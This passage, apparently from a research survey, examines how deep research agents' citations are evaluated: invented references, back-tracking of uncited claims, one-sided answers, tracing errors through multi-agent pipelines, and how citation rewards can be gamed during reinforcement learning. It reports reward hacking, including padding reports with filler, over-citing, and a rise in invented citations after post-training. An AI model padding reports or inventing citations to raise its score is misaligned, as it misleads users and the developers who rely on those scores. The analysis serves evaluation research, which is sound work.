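| 150 | 99.2% | 16.7% | 100.0% | 57.9% |

As the number of calls rose from 2 to 150, the fact-check score fell by 62 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 22 for Claude, or 42 on average. Relevance and the share of working links both stayed above 92%. Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload, because a model with more pages to combine is more likely to credit a fact to the wrong page. Another possibility is that more research leads to more claims that draw on several pages, which fail when each source is checked alone.

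The percentages may come from only a few dozen citations, so their exact values may be imprecise. For example, 48 and 30 out of 49 would give Claude's scores at 50 calls. GPT-5.4's decline is too large to be chance, but Claude's is less certain.

More browsing raised FS-Researcher's scores for comprehensiveness and insight. A developer who tracked only those scores and the share of working links could therefore make an agent search more without noticing that its citations were getting worse.

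Testing whether a link works needs no language model, and testing whether the page supports the claim has become cheap. Han and colleagues report that GPT-5 mini can check 1,000 claims for $12.84 one at a time, or for $3.46 in groups of 20. The price falls to $0.95 if the model sees only the most relevant passages of each page, but the check is then somewhat less accurate. Most benchmarks with a citation score already check for support. The main exceptions give credit for a relevant title instead.

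### Invented papers and altered quotes

An evaluator who downloads the cited pages will catch most invented web addresses, because they don't load. ScholarQA-CS2 relies on quotes from the agent, so it lacks this check, as Bragg and colleagues acknowledge.

They dealt with the most obvious risk by discarding the quotes of any system without access to real literature, which would probably have invented them and received an inflated score. Such a system can still get half credit for a title that sounds relevant, whether or not the paper exists. The precaution also doesn't apply to an agent that can search the literature but misquotes what it finds. Hwang and colleagues note that all eight deep research systems in the benchmark can supply excerpts, so the scores of the main competitors depend on quotes that nobody has compared with the papers.

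Onweller and colleagues cite research that found commercial models invent references at rates of 11% to 57%. Invented references also appear in published work. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026), a survey of evaluation methods, describes an audit of 17,842 papers from computational linguistics venues. The auditors screened 741,656 references, checked the suspicious ones by hand and flagged 295 papers, or 1.65%.

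That audit also shows that existence checks work on a large scale if people only have to examine the doubtful cases. A classifier could help find those. The survey lists one that uses only the text of a reference, such as its title and authors, without looking the paper up. Given one confirmed and one unconfirmed reference, it would pick out the unconfirmed one about 88% of the time, or 83% when the references came from a language model it had not been trained on. "Unconfirmed" means that the original audit found no match, so some of those papers may be real but obscure.

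Checking that cited papers exist and quotes are accurate would need little new software for ScholarQA-CS2, because the benchmark's search tools can already look up a paper by title and search for passages within chosen papers. Looking up each cited title would catch most invented papers, and searching the text would catch most altered quotes where the full text is available. Paywalled papers and web pages outside the collection would still need another method.

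On the open web, a failed download doesn't prove that an agent invented the page, because paywalls, blocked access and timeouts look the same to the evaluator. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* avoids this problem by comparing a report's links with the system's log of the pages it retrieved and counting any address that isn't in the log as invented.

### Claims without citations

Citation precision excludes uncited claims, and citation recall scores a false uncited claim the same as a true one whose source is cited two sentences earlier. DEER separates these cases by having a language model sort every claim in a report into six types.

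| Type | Where the support is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | In the same sentence | Layered solar cells exceed 45% efficiency in the lab (with a citation) |
| B | Elsewhere in the same section | The layered structure explains the gain |
| C | In an earlier section | The findings agree with earlier solar-cell studies |
| D | None, because the claim is a recap | This report reviewed recent advances |
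| E | None needed | Photosynthesis turns light into chemical energy |
| F | Needed but missing | The panels last 50 years without degrading |

For types B and C, the model also records which earlier sentence the claim depends on. A program then adds that sentence's citations to the claim's own, a step that Han and colleagues call back-tracking:

Sources to check = the claim's own citations + the citations of the sentences it depends on

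DEER then checks claims of types A to C against those sources. In the ten-claim example, suppose claim 9 repeats a finding from an earlier section and claim 10 has no source anywhere. Claim 9 inherits a citation, and claim 10 is not checked. If the inherited source supports claim 9, and the judge accepts claim 7's two sources together, eight of the nine remaining claims pass. DEER reports a claim factuality of 89%, while ordinary citation recall is 70%.

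Nobody has checked whether claim 10 is true. The claim affects only a separate score, evidence coverage, which is the share of all claims that belong to types A to C (90% here). Evidence coverage also falls when a report adds a recap or common knowledge, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that sources are missing.

Back-tracking is only moderately accurate. Han and colleagues tested it on 131 claims that the model had correctly placed in type B or C. On average, 71% of the citations it recovered were right, and it recovered 74% of those it should have. A simpler method, which takes every citation within a window of five sentences, scored 68% and 80% on these measures. The model's sorting into types was also unreliable, with an F1 score below 70 out of 100. If the model mistakes a type F claim for common knowledge, the missing source goes undetected.

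DEER's support check also seems too strict. In a sample labelled by people, 82 claims had support and 5 did not. The configuration that Han and colleagues chose for its low price agreed with 77% of the labels, but accepting every claim would have agreed with 94%. On a second set with deliberately falsified claims, the configuration agreed with 88% of the labels. The check is therefore good at catching errors, but it probably understates how many claims in an ordinary report have support.

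The whole DEER evaluation, including grading report quality, costs about $0.50 to $1 per report, so price isn't a good reason to skip uncited claims. Yet most benchmarks skip them. Han and colleagues compared their method with nine other benchmarks' methods and found that only two fully check uncited claims. DeepScholar-Bench uses citations from nearby sentences, and ReportBench searches the web for evidence. Unlike back-tracking, a web search can test claim 10 in the example.

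### Accurate citations to bad sources

Ben Avraham and colleagues tested whether existing evaluators can detect a false claim when the cited page supports it. They prepared 15 true claims with supporting citations and 15 plausible false ones with citations that supported them equally well, then replaced more and more of the true claims with false ones. The score from FACT, the citation check in DeepResearch Bench, stayed the same even when every claim was false.

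FACT's result was almost guaranteed, since the test was designed so that every citation supported its claim. The test confirms that the gap exists, but it doesn't measure how often agents rely on pages that are wrong. DREAM's factuality score, which is based on web searches for evidence on each claim and ignores the report's citations, fell steadily as the false claims increased.

In a second test, on outdated information, the researchers took 20 questions whose answers change quickly and produced three reports on each. One used current information from December 2025, and the other two simulated what a writer would have known in January 2025 and January 2024. Under RACE, which grades report quality in DeepResearch Bench, the January 2025 reports got the same comprehensiveness score as the current ones, 50.0. DREAM's coverage score fell from 79 for the current reports to 45 for the January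 2025 reports and 22 for the January 2024 reports.

The difference comes from the checklists. For the question about TikTok's legal status, RACE's checklist required the report to give the deadline for a sale, so an expired date could satisfy it. DREAM uses an agent with web search to write its checklist, which required the current deadline of 23 January 2026.

Good citations also don't guarantee a sound argument. When Ben Avraham and colleagues added flaws such as circular reasoning to reports on ten questions, RACE scores fell by about 9% on average, and some flawed reports scored higher than the originals. DREAM's reasoning score fell by about 40%. The researchers designed both DREAM and the tests, so the results are more convincing as criticism of the older scores than as evidence that DREAM works well in general.

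A comparison of three open-source agents shows how far citation quality and accuracy can diverge. Citation integrity combines the share of claims that have a citation with the share of cited claims that match their source. Both scores run from 0 to 100.

| Agent | Citation integrity | Factuality |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain Open Deep Research, on GPT-5 | 15.9 | 44.6 |
| Smolagents Open Deep Research, on Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.8 | 58.2 |
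| Tongyi Deep Research | 1.0 | 55.1 |

LangChain's agent had the best citations of the three but the least accurate claims, so ranking the agents by citations would have put it first. Three agents running on different models are too few to establish a pattern.

Searching for independent evidence takes longer and costs more than reading the cited page, though Ben Avraham and colleagues give no figure. The result also depends on which pages the search engine returns. If most of them repeat the same error, the evaluator may accept it. ReportBench uses web search to check uncited claims, but few benchmarks use it to check cited ones.

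### Weak and one-sided sources

A support check can also judge the quality of the source with almost no extra work. In DEER, the model that checks a claim also labels the cited page as reliable or unreliable. Journals and official statistics count as reliable, while personal blogs and social media posts don't. DEER then reports the share of references that are reliable and support the claims they're cited for. This is a rough test, because a specialist's blog can be more accurate than an old journal article.

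DEER also scores how evenly a report spreads its citations. It squares each source's share of the citations and adds up the results to get *H*. With *N* sources, the score is:

Diversity = 10 × (1 − (*H* − 1/*N*) ÷ (1 − 1/*N*))

If a report cites five sources twice each, *H* is 0.2 and the score is 10. If it cites one source six times and the other four once each, *H* is 0.4 and the score is 7.5. The score falls when a report relies heavily on one page but, like a count of effective citations, it doesn't distinguish copies from independent sources. A report that cites only two sources, equally often, can also score 10.

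Even a varied set of reliable sources can present only one side of a dispute. Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues test for this in *DeepTRACE*, which has eight measures based on user complaints. In August 2025, they put 303 questions to commercial search engines and deep research agents. Of the questions, 168 were debate questions with a built-in slant, such as why alternative energy can't replace fossil fuels. The first two measures in the table apply only to the debate questions.

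| Measure | What it counts | GPT-5 | Gemini | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided answers | Answers without points both for and against | 54.7% | 80.1% | 63.1% |
| Overconfident answers | One-sided answers in the most confident tone | 15.2% | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Relevant statements | Statements that help answer the question | 87.5% | 12.4% | 22.5% |
| Uncited sources | Listed sources that the text never cites | 0.0% | 14.5% | 57.5% |
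| Unsupported statements | Relevant statements that no listed source supports | 12.5% | 53.6% | 97.5% |
| Source necessity | Listed sources needed to support the supported statements | 87.5% | 33.1% | 5.5% |
| Citation accuracy | Citations whose source supports the statement | 79.1% | 50.3% | 58.0% |
| Citation thoroughness | Accurate citations as a share of all possible accurate ones | 87.5% | 27.1% | 9.1% |

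An answer counts as balanced if it includes a single opposing point, so these rates of one-sidedness are high. Microsoft's Copilot had the highest, at 95%. GPT-5's answers also took opposite sides of the same debate depending on how the question was phrased. A citation check wouldn't reveal this, because there are usually pages to support either side. But if the evidence clearly favours one answer, adding a weak objection improves the balance score without making the report more accurate.

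The deep research agents were less overconfident than most of the search engines, whose rates ranged from 19% to 82%. Lower confidence helps readers somewhat, but it doesn't show them which arguments are missing.

Some of the other figures look doubtful, so the paper's measures are more useful than its exact results. Three of GPT-5's scores are exactly 87.5%, an odd coincidence for separate measures. Perplexity's averages imply about six citations per report, three or four of them accurate, but its unsupported rate implies only about one supported, relevant statement for every six reports. Both could be true only if nearly all the accurate citations belonged to statements that the judge considered irrelevant, which seems unlikely. The paper also gives Gemini's citation accuracy as both 50.3% and 40.3%.

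Two of the measures also conflict. An agent gets a higher thoroughness score by citing every source that supports a statement, including redundant ones, but source necessity falls when a report lists sources it doesn't need.

Calculating both requires comparing every statement with every listed source. GPT-5's reports averaged about 142 statements and 18 sources, which makes roughly 2,600 comparisons per report, while checking only the cited pairs would take about 200. At DEER's price for grouped checks, the full comparison would cost about $9 per report instead of 70 cents. One-sidedness is much cheaper to measure, because the judge only has to label each statement as for, against or neutral. DEER has rubric items on the balance of perspectives, but a citation score alone doesn't measure that balance.

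### Where in the agent a mistake begins

A deep research agent is often several agents working together. Searchers collect and summarise pages, researchers turn the results into notes, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. A score for the report can't show which agent introduced an unsupported claim.

*Who is the Agent to Blame?*, published in August 2026, traces such mistakes in the three open-source systems that led DeepResearch Bench's ranking in May: Nvidia's AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit. The method compares each agent's sentences with the material that the agent itself received. A sentence can go wrong in four ways:

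- The input doesn't fully support it (a hallucination).
- It relies on input that had no citation.
- It has no citation, although its input did.
- It has some citations but omits others that it needs.

To trace an error, the method starts with a badly sourced sentence in the final report and checks whether the agent that wrote it represented its input correctly. If so, the method checks the agent that supplied that input, and continues back until it finds a mistake or reaches an original page.

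The researchers ran each agent on 20 tasks and sampled up to ten sentences per agent per task. Citation recall for the final reports was 58.7% for AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit.

| System | Agent | Outputs with a mistake | Share of final-report errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | Orchestrator | 30.9% | 84.7% |
| AI-Q | Planner | 22.0% | 0% |
| AI-Q | Researcher | 70.8% | 14.8% |
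| AI-Q | Searcher, summaries | 62.0% | 0.4% |
| AI-Q | Searcher, extracts | 3.8% | 0% |
| MS-Agent | Orchestrator | 16.8% | 52.6% |
| MS-Agent | Reporter (writes chapters) | 61.6% | 47.4% |
| MS-Agent | Researcher | 46.6% | 0% |
| MS-Agent | Searcher, summaries | 0.9% | 0% |
| MS-Agent | Searcher, extracts | 6.4% | 0% |
| TrajectoryKit | Orchestrator | 92.5% | 100% |
| TrajectoryKit | Researcher | 50.0% | 0% |
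| TrajectoryKit | Searcher, summaries | 14.9% | 0% |

Agents that handled one page at a time made the fewest mistakes. AI-Q's searcher summarises all the results of a query together, and 62% of the sentences in its summaries had a mistake, compared with 0.9% in MS-Agent's summaries of single pages.

AI-Q's orchestrator made fewer mistakes than its researcher but was blamed for most errors in the final report, partly because the tracing works backwards and stops at the first agent it finds at fault. If a researcher invents a figure and the orchestrator then drops a needed citation from the same sentence, only the orchestrator may be blamed. The last column therefore shows the last agent at fault before the final report, which isn't always the agent that made the first mistake.

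The systems also failed in different ways. Hallucinations made up about 31% of the final-report errors in AI-Q and 11% in MS-Agent, where most errors were missing or incomplete citations. They made up 95% in TrajectoryKit, which runs on a much smaller model. Its orchestrator often attached a precise but invented statistic to a real source. TrajectoryKit's RACE score was still competitive with MS-Agent's, so a developer who looked only at report quality would have missed the problem.

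The labels are uncertain. On 50 sentences from AI-Q, the method's labels matched those of human annotators 76% of the time. The researchers didn't report a similar check for the other two systems.

Two changes to AI-Q suggest that the diagnosis is still useful. One replaced the researcher's notes with extracts from the pages those notes cited, and the other added an instruction for the orchestrator not to use uncited information.

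| Version of AI-Q | Citation recall | Citation precision | RACE score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5% | 87.6% | 52.6 |
| Extracts instead of notes | 69.7% | 94.1% | 52.4 |
| Instruction to use only cited information | 69.6% | 91.0% | 52.6 |

Across 50 tasks, recall rose by about five points with either change. The standard errors are three to four points, so the gain could be chance, although it appeared with both changes. The RACE score barely moved, so it would not have shown the improvement either.

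This kind of tracing requires several language-model calls for each sentence at each stage, and separate code to read each system's logs. The larger obstacle is access to the logs, which outside evaluators don't have for commercial products. FACT, ScholarQA-CS2 and DEER all grade only the finished report, so finding the source of an error is left to each system's developers.

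## What happens when agents are trained on citation scores

Developers also use these scores to train agents. In reinforcement learning, an agent writes several reports on the same question, a program scores them, and training makes the agent more likely to repeat what it did in the higher-scoring ones. If padding raises the score, the agent can learn to pad.

### A citation reward step by step

*DEEPRUBRIC* trains an agent with 8 billion parameters, using a citation reward adapted from *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2026). A program splits the agent's report into cited and uncited claims, then a language-model judge grades each cited claim twice.

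- **Recall** is 1 if the cited text fully supports the claim, 0.5 if it partially supports it, and 0 if it doesn't support it.
- **Precision** is 1 if the cited text is relevant to the claim, and 0 if it isn't.

The claim's score is the F1 of the two, so a partially supported claim with a relevant source gets 0.67 rather than 0.5. The grades are also lenient, because the judge is instructed to count a claim as fully supported if the source backs "most" of it. An uncited claim scores 0 if it needs a citation and 1 if it doesn't.

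The reward then adds a score for structure:

Structure = *Q* × (0.7 + 0.1*d* + 0.2*n*)

Citation reward = 0.6 × average claim score + 0.4 × structure

*Q* is the share of cited sources that the agent retrieved, multiplied by the share of cited passages that are longer than a fragment (at least four words and 18 characters). The spread score *d* is highest when citations are evenly distributed through the report. The count score *n* is the number of different valid sources divided by six, capped at 1.

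DR Tulu's structure score checks only that the agent retrieved the sources it cites. DEEPRUBRIC added the bonuses for spread and number of sources.

### Which padding pays

The ten-claim report from earlier shows what this reward encourages. Suppose its nine citations go to nine retrieved pages and are evenly spread, which gives a structure score of 1. Suppose also that claims 9 and 10 need citations. The table assumes that each added sentence counts as one claim and that the structure score stays the same.

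| Change to the report | Average claim score | Citation reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| Add ten transitions or summaries without citations | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Add ten obvious claims, each with a good source | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Restate claim 1 ten times with the same source | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Add an irrelevant second source to claims 1 to 6 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| Add ten facts that need a source but have none | 0.35 | 0.61 |
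| Delete claims 8, 9 and 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Three kinds of padding increase the reward equally, and the easiest, a string of transitions, requires no research. The reward discourages unsourced facts. Irrelevant extra sources don't lower it, because the judge sees all of a claim's sources together. If a report cites fewer than six different sources, adding irrelevant ones raises the reward slightly.

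These gains are small in the full reward because citations make up only 20% of it. Rubric coverage makes up 50%, output format 20% and the number of searches 10%. Ten padding sentences would add 0.018 to the total. An average training task has seven rubric items. If they had equal weights, moving up one step on the judge's 0-to-4 scale for a single item would also add about 0.018. Deleting the three bad claims would add 0.036, but losing full credit for one rubric item as a result would subtract about twice that.

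A small gain can still influence training, because the method compares eight reports on the same question, and padding could make one score higher than another that is otherwise equal. The reward doesn't penalise length, which is limited only by a cap of 28,288 tokens per response.

The benchmark results don't show whether the agent learned to pad. On ScholarQA-CS2, reinforcement learning raised its citation precision from 83.9% to 91.5% and its citation recall from 61.4% to 72.2%. Answer relevance hardly changed (94.2% before, 94.0% after), which suggests the agent added little off-topic padding, but on-topic padding could have gone unnoticed.

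### DR Tulu with and without the citation reward

DR Tulu's citations improved even more. Shao and colleagues first used supervised training on about 16,000 examples of good research, then ran 4,000 steps of reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, the model's citation precision on ScholarQA-CS2 rose by 25.2 points and its citation recall by 20.0.

The citation reward was on for only about a third of the training, so it may not explain the results. Shao and colleagues turned it off after step 650 because it had stopped improving results and its many calls to the judge slowed training. They turned it on again from step 3,350 because citation performance had dropped. The table combines their results with scores that *DEEPRUBRIC* reports for two intermediate versions.

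| Training step | Citation reward since the previous row | Citation precision | Citation recall | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | | 65.3% | 51.6% | 81.4% |
| 1,000 | On until step 650 | 90.6% | 76.1% | 84.8% |
| 1,900 | Off | 88.6% | 73.7% | 89.6% |
| 4,000 | On from step 3,350 | 90.5% | 71.6% | 92.4% |

All of the improvement in citations had happened by step 1,000. After that, coverage kept rising while recall fell by 4.5 points, which would fit an agent that covers more material without citing sources for all of it. But small differences could be noise, since the two papers report different overall scores at step 1,000 (85.8 and 86.7).

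Shao and colleagues also tested the citation reward directly by training two copies of the step-650 model to step 1,300, one with the reward and one without. Averaged over four benchmarks, the copy with the reward scored 60.6 and the copy without it scored 61.2. On ScholarQA-CS2, where citations make up half of the score, the copy with the reward scored 86.4 and the copy without it scored 86.7.

The researchers conclude that the rubric reward was responsible for most of the improvement. This is fair for steps 650 to 1,300, but both copies had already trained with the citation reward for 650 steps, so the test can't show what would have happened without it from the start. The later drop in citation performance suggests that the agent keeps citing well for several hundred steps after the reward ends before getting worse.

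### Rubrics that change during training

The rubric reward in DR Tulu comes from a list of criteria that changes as the agent learns. Before training, a language model searches the web or the scientific literature for each question and writes a permanent set of criteria. At every training step, another model compares the agent's latest answers to a question and proposes up to five new criteria. These describe either strengths that the existing list misses or faults that lose an answer points.

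The system then scores all the answers on every item and discards any new item on which they all get the same score. It keeps the five remaining new items on which the answers' scores vary most. This raised average benchmark scores by up to 2 points compared with using the permanent items alone.

Shao and colleagues say negative rubric items can catch faults such as copying retrieved text to raise citation precision, but their only detailed demonstration concerns a different fault. They trained a model without search tools on a single request, for a survey paper about a way of combining language models with search, and some of its answers contained irrelevant Python code. Such answers became rarer under a changing rubric, which added items against irrelevant code, but not under a fixed one. The fixed rubric was a weak baseline because it had only one item, about naming the first paper on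 the subject.

Negative items could penalise padding in the same way, but only while some answers have more of it than others. If all eight answers to a question are equally padded, the instructions tell the model not to propose an item about padding, and the system would discard such an item anyway because it couldn't separate the answers. The same limit applies to any other flaw that all the answers share equally.

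The length of DR Tulu's output fell early in training, rose slowly, then fell again after thousands of steps. Shao and colleagues suggest that the model first dropped unsuccessful habits from supervised training and later learned to stay within its limits, including a cap of 16,384 tokens. Their length figures include the text returned by search tools, so they can't show whether the reports themselves got longer or shorter. On ScholarQA-CS2, the finished agent's answers were 29% as long as those of OpenAI's agent and had 36 citations on average, compared with 80 for OpenAI's.

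When Shao and colleagues skipped supervised training, the model reached a higher training reward but did far worse on the benchmarks. One of their explanations is that it learned preferences specific to GPT-4.1-mini, the judge used in training.

### Judges that err in opposite directions

A citation reward depends on the judge that checks the citations. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested eight language models as judges. They built one long report on 25 topics, with 624 pairs of claims and citations, and altered about 60% of the claims so that the citations no longer fitted. Each judge made 1,248 decisions, two for each pair: whether the page was relevant and whether it supported the claim. Six language models proposed the correct answers, and a person reviewed every one.

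On support, the judges' F1 scores ranged from 0.65 to 0.75, and the differences were within the margin of error. But judges with similar scores could make very different mistakes. Combining the published rates gives these approximate counts for two of them:

| | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| F1 score for support | 0.671 | 0.649 |
| Good citations rejected, out of 115 | 21 | 54 |
| Bad citations accepted, out of 509 | 71 | 12 |

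As a judge, GPT-5.4-mini accepts about six times as many bad citations as GPT-OSS-120B, which rejects more than twice as many good ones as GPT-5.4-mini. An agent trained with the lenient judge could learn that a loosely related page is often good enough. Leung and colleagues suggest that training with a strict judge might instead lead an agent to hedge too much or cite too little.

Under DEEPRUBRIC's rule, a strict judge would also strengthen the incentive to write filler. If the judge wrongly rejected 47% of good citations, as GPT-OSS-120B did, a well-sourced claim would score 0.53 on average, while a transition sentence would still score 1.

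Overall, the judges' more common error was rejecting good citations. They caught at least 86% of even the subtlest alterations, and on relevance all eight passed fewer citations than they should have. Hwang and colleagues found the opposite for the ScholarQA-CS2 judge, which was usually too lenient, so a judge's bias has to be measured for each model, set of instructions and kind of report. Price was a poor guide to accuracy. The most expensive judge cost 49 times as much as the cheapest, yet GPT-5-mini, the third-cheapest, was the best at judging relevance.

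The test is limited to a single report in which only 18% of the citations are good, a far smaller share than in a typical agent's report. Leung and colleagues also didn't train an agent with any of the judges, so their predictions about training are plausible but untested.

Experiments on other tasks show that weak judges distort training. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and scientific questions and regraded the answers with stronger judges. Large gains under a weak judge didn't carry over to the stronger ones, and the problem grew as training went on. Typical failures were answers that met only part of a requirement or only touched on the right topic. Stronger judges reduced the problem but didn't remove it. Even when the stronger judges preferred the trained model on the rubric, judges without a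 rubric preferred the original model.

### More citations without more words

The clearest evidence that a reward can teach a model to cite too much comes from a much simpler task than deep research. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to explain why a program allowed or blocked an action. The program checks ten features, such as the user's role, and the model has to cite the ones that mattered. There are only 124,416 possible combinations of feature values, so the researchers could calculate exactly which features explain each decision.

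They then trained the model with a flawed reward that checked whether the cited features were enough to explain the decision, but not whether all of them were needed. The model learned to cite more, reaching an average of 7.5 features in one run and 8.6 in another. In one example from late in training, it cited eight features where three would have been enough. The final model scored 0.94 out of 1 on the flawed reward, while its true score had fallen from 0.73 to 0.67. Training with the exact reward raised the true score to 0.87.

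A reward based only on recall had a similar effect. The number of cited features rose from 6.1 to 7.4, and the model ended with a reward of 0.97 and a true score of 0.69. Word counts stayed normal in the runs with the first flawed reward, so a length penalty probably wouldn't have caught the padding.

The citations in Arunkumar and colleagues' experiment are features of a decision, not documents. When they repeated the experiment with other models and settings, the size of the damage varied. It appeared in all ten repeat runs but was statistically clear in only seven. Using a language-model judge as the reward did no harm in their setting. The flaw they studied is still very similar to one in the DR Tulu and DEEPRUBRIC rewards, which can't detect an irrelevant source next to a good one.

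A reward that counted citations without checking them would be worse. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, studied open language models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into an assistant. The rate of invented citations rose from 4.8% to 56.7%, and asking post-trained models for citations raised it sharply. Naboulsi also built a scorer that used only surface features of the citations. It scored the post-trained models' answers higher 86% of the time, mainly because they contained more citations.

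Naboulsi's verdict on whether this is reward hacking is "possibly, but not proven", because the models may simply have been following the instruction to cite. Proving it would require changing the reward during training, which the study didn't do. DR Tulu and DEEPRUBRIC guard against the crudest form of reward hacking by giving no structure credit for sources the agent never retrieved.

### Do trained agents write longer reports?

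There is little direct evidence on deep research agents. The clearest report is *O-Researcher* (OPPO AI Agent Team, 2026), which found that its agent's average response length rose steadily during reinforcement learning and that the agent also opened more web pages. A language-model judge's ratings for comprehensiveness, insight, instruction-following and readability made up 60% of the reward. The rest depended on tool use and formatting, with no citation reward and no length penalty.

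The team thought the increase showed that the agent had learned to write more detailed reports. That may be right, since the agent was also reading more, but a judge that favours length would produce the same trend. "Response length" in this kind of training also often includes the model's reasoning and search queries, so the reports may have grown less than the reported increase.

The same thing happens in other tasks when extra words can earn points but never lose them. *AffectGPT-RL* (2026) describes a model trained to name the emotions in a video. The reward ignored synonyms, so every extra word was another chance to match the correct answer, and the model began producing long lists of emotions. The researchers then multiplied the reward by a penalty for naming too many. A coverage rubric has the same weakness if an agent can add claims until some of them match.

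*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out a random part of the rubric at each training step so that an agent can't rely on a fixed template. This may make particular items harder to exploit, but it shouldn't reduce padding much, because a report that covers more of the full rubric will, on average, also cover more of a random part of it.

### Length penalties and their cost

The obvious remedy is a length penalty, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends for research agents but does not test. In *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026), reinforcement learning with a rubric had made a model's reasoning and answers much longer, so the researchers added a penalty that began at 8,000 tokens of reasoning and cut the reward to zero at 16,000. The reasoning became much shorter, but the model's benchmark score fell from 24.6 to 20.9.

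That penalty applied to the reasoning, not the answer. Penalising only the finished report would make more sense for a deep research agent, because the agent could still search and think as much as it needs.

Another approach is to remove the preference for length from the grader. Many developers train assistants with a reward model, a language model trained on human preferences to score answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, each with a wrong answer, a short correct answer and a wordy correct answer. The wrong answers and the short correct ones averaged just under 200 words, and the wordy correct ones averaged 477. A model without a length bias should score the correct answer above the wrong one equally often, whether the correct answer is short or wordy.

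All five were biased, but in different directions. An older model favoured wordy answers. Several newer ones, trained on data selected to remove that preference, had overcorrected and sometimes preferred a wrong answer to a wordy correct one. An agent trained with one of these newer models might learn to leave out useful detail.

Fein and colleagues reduced the bias without retraining the models. They averaged a model's internal activity for wordy answers and for short ones, and took the difference as the direction that represents length, **p**. They then removed that direction from the model's internal state **h** before it produced a score:

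**h**′ = **h** − (**p** · **h**) **p**

This narrowed the gap between short and wordy answers in both kinds of model without reducing accuracy on the short answers. The method didn't work well on more complicated biases, such as a preference for answers that agree with the user or for the style of a particular language model.

Nobody appears to have tried this on the judges that train deep research agents. It requires access to a model's internal activity, which rules out a commercial judge such as GPT-4.1-mini. An open model, like the one that grades DEEPRUBRIC's reports, could be adjusted this way. But removing the judge's preference for length wouldn't remove the rewards for transitions and obvious claims shown in the table above, because those come from the formula.
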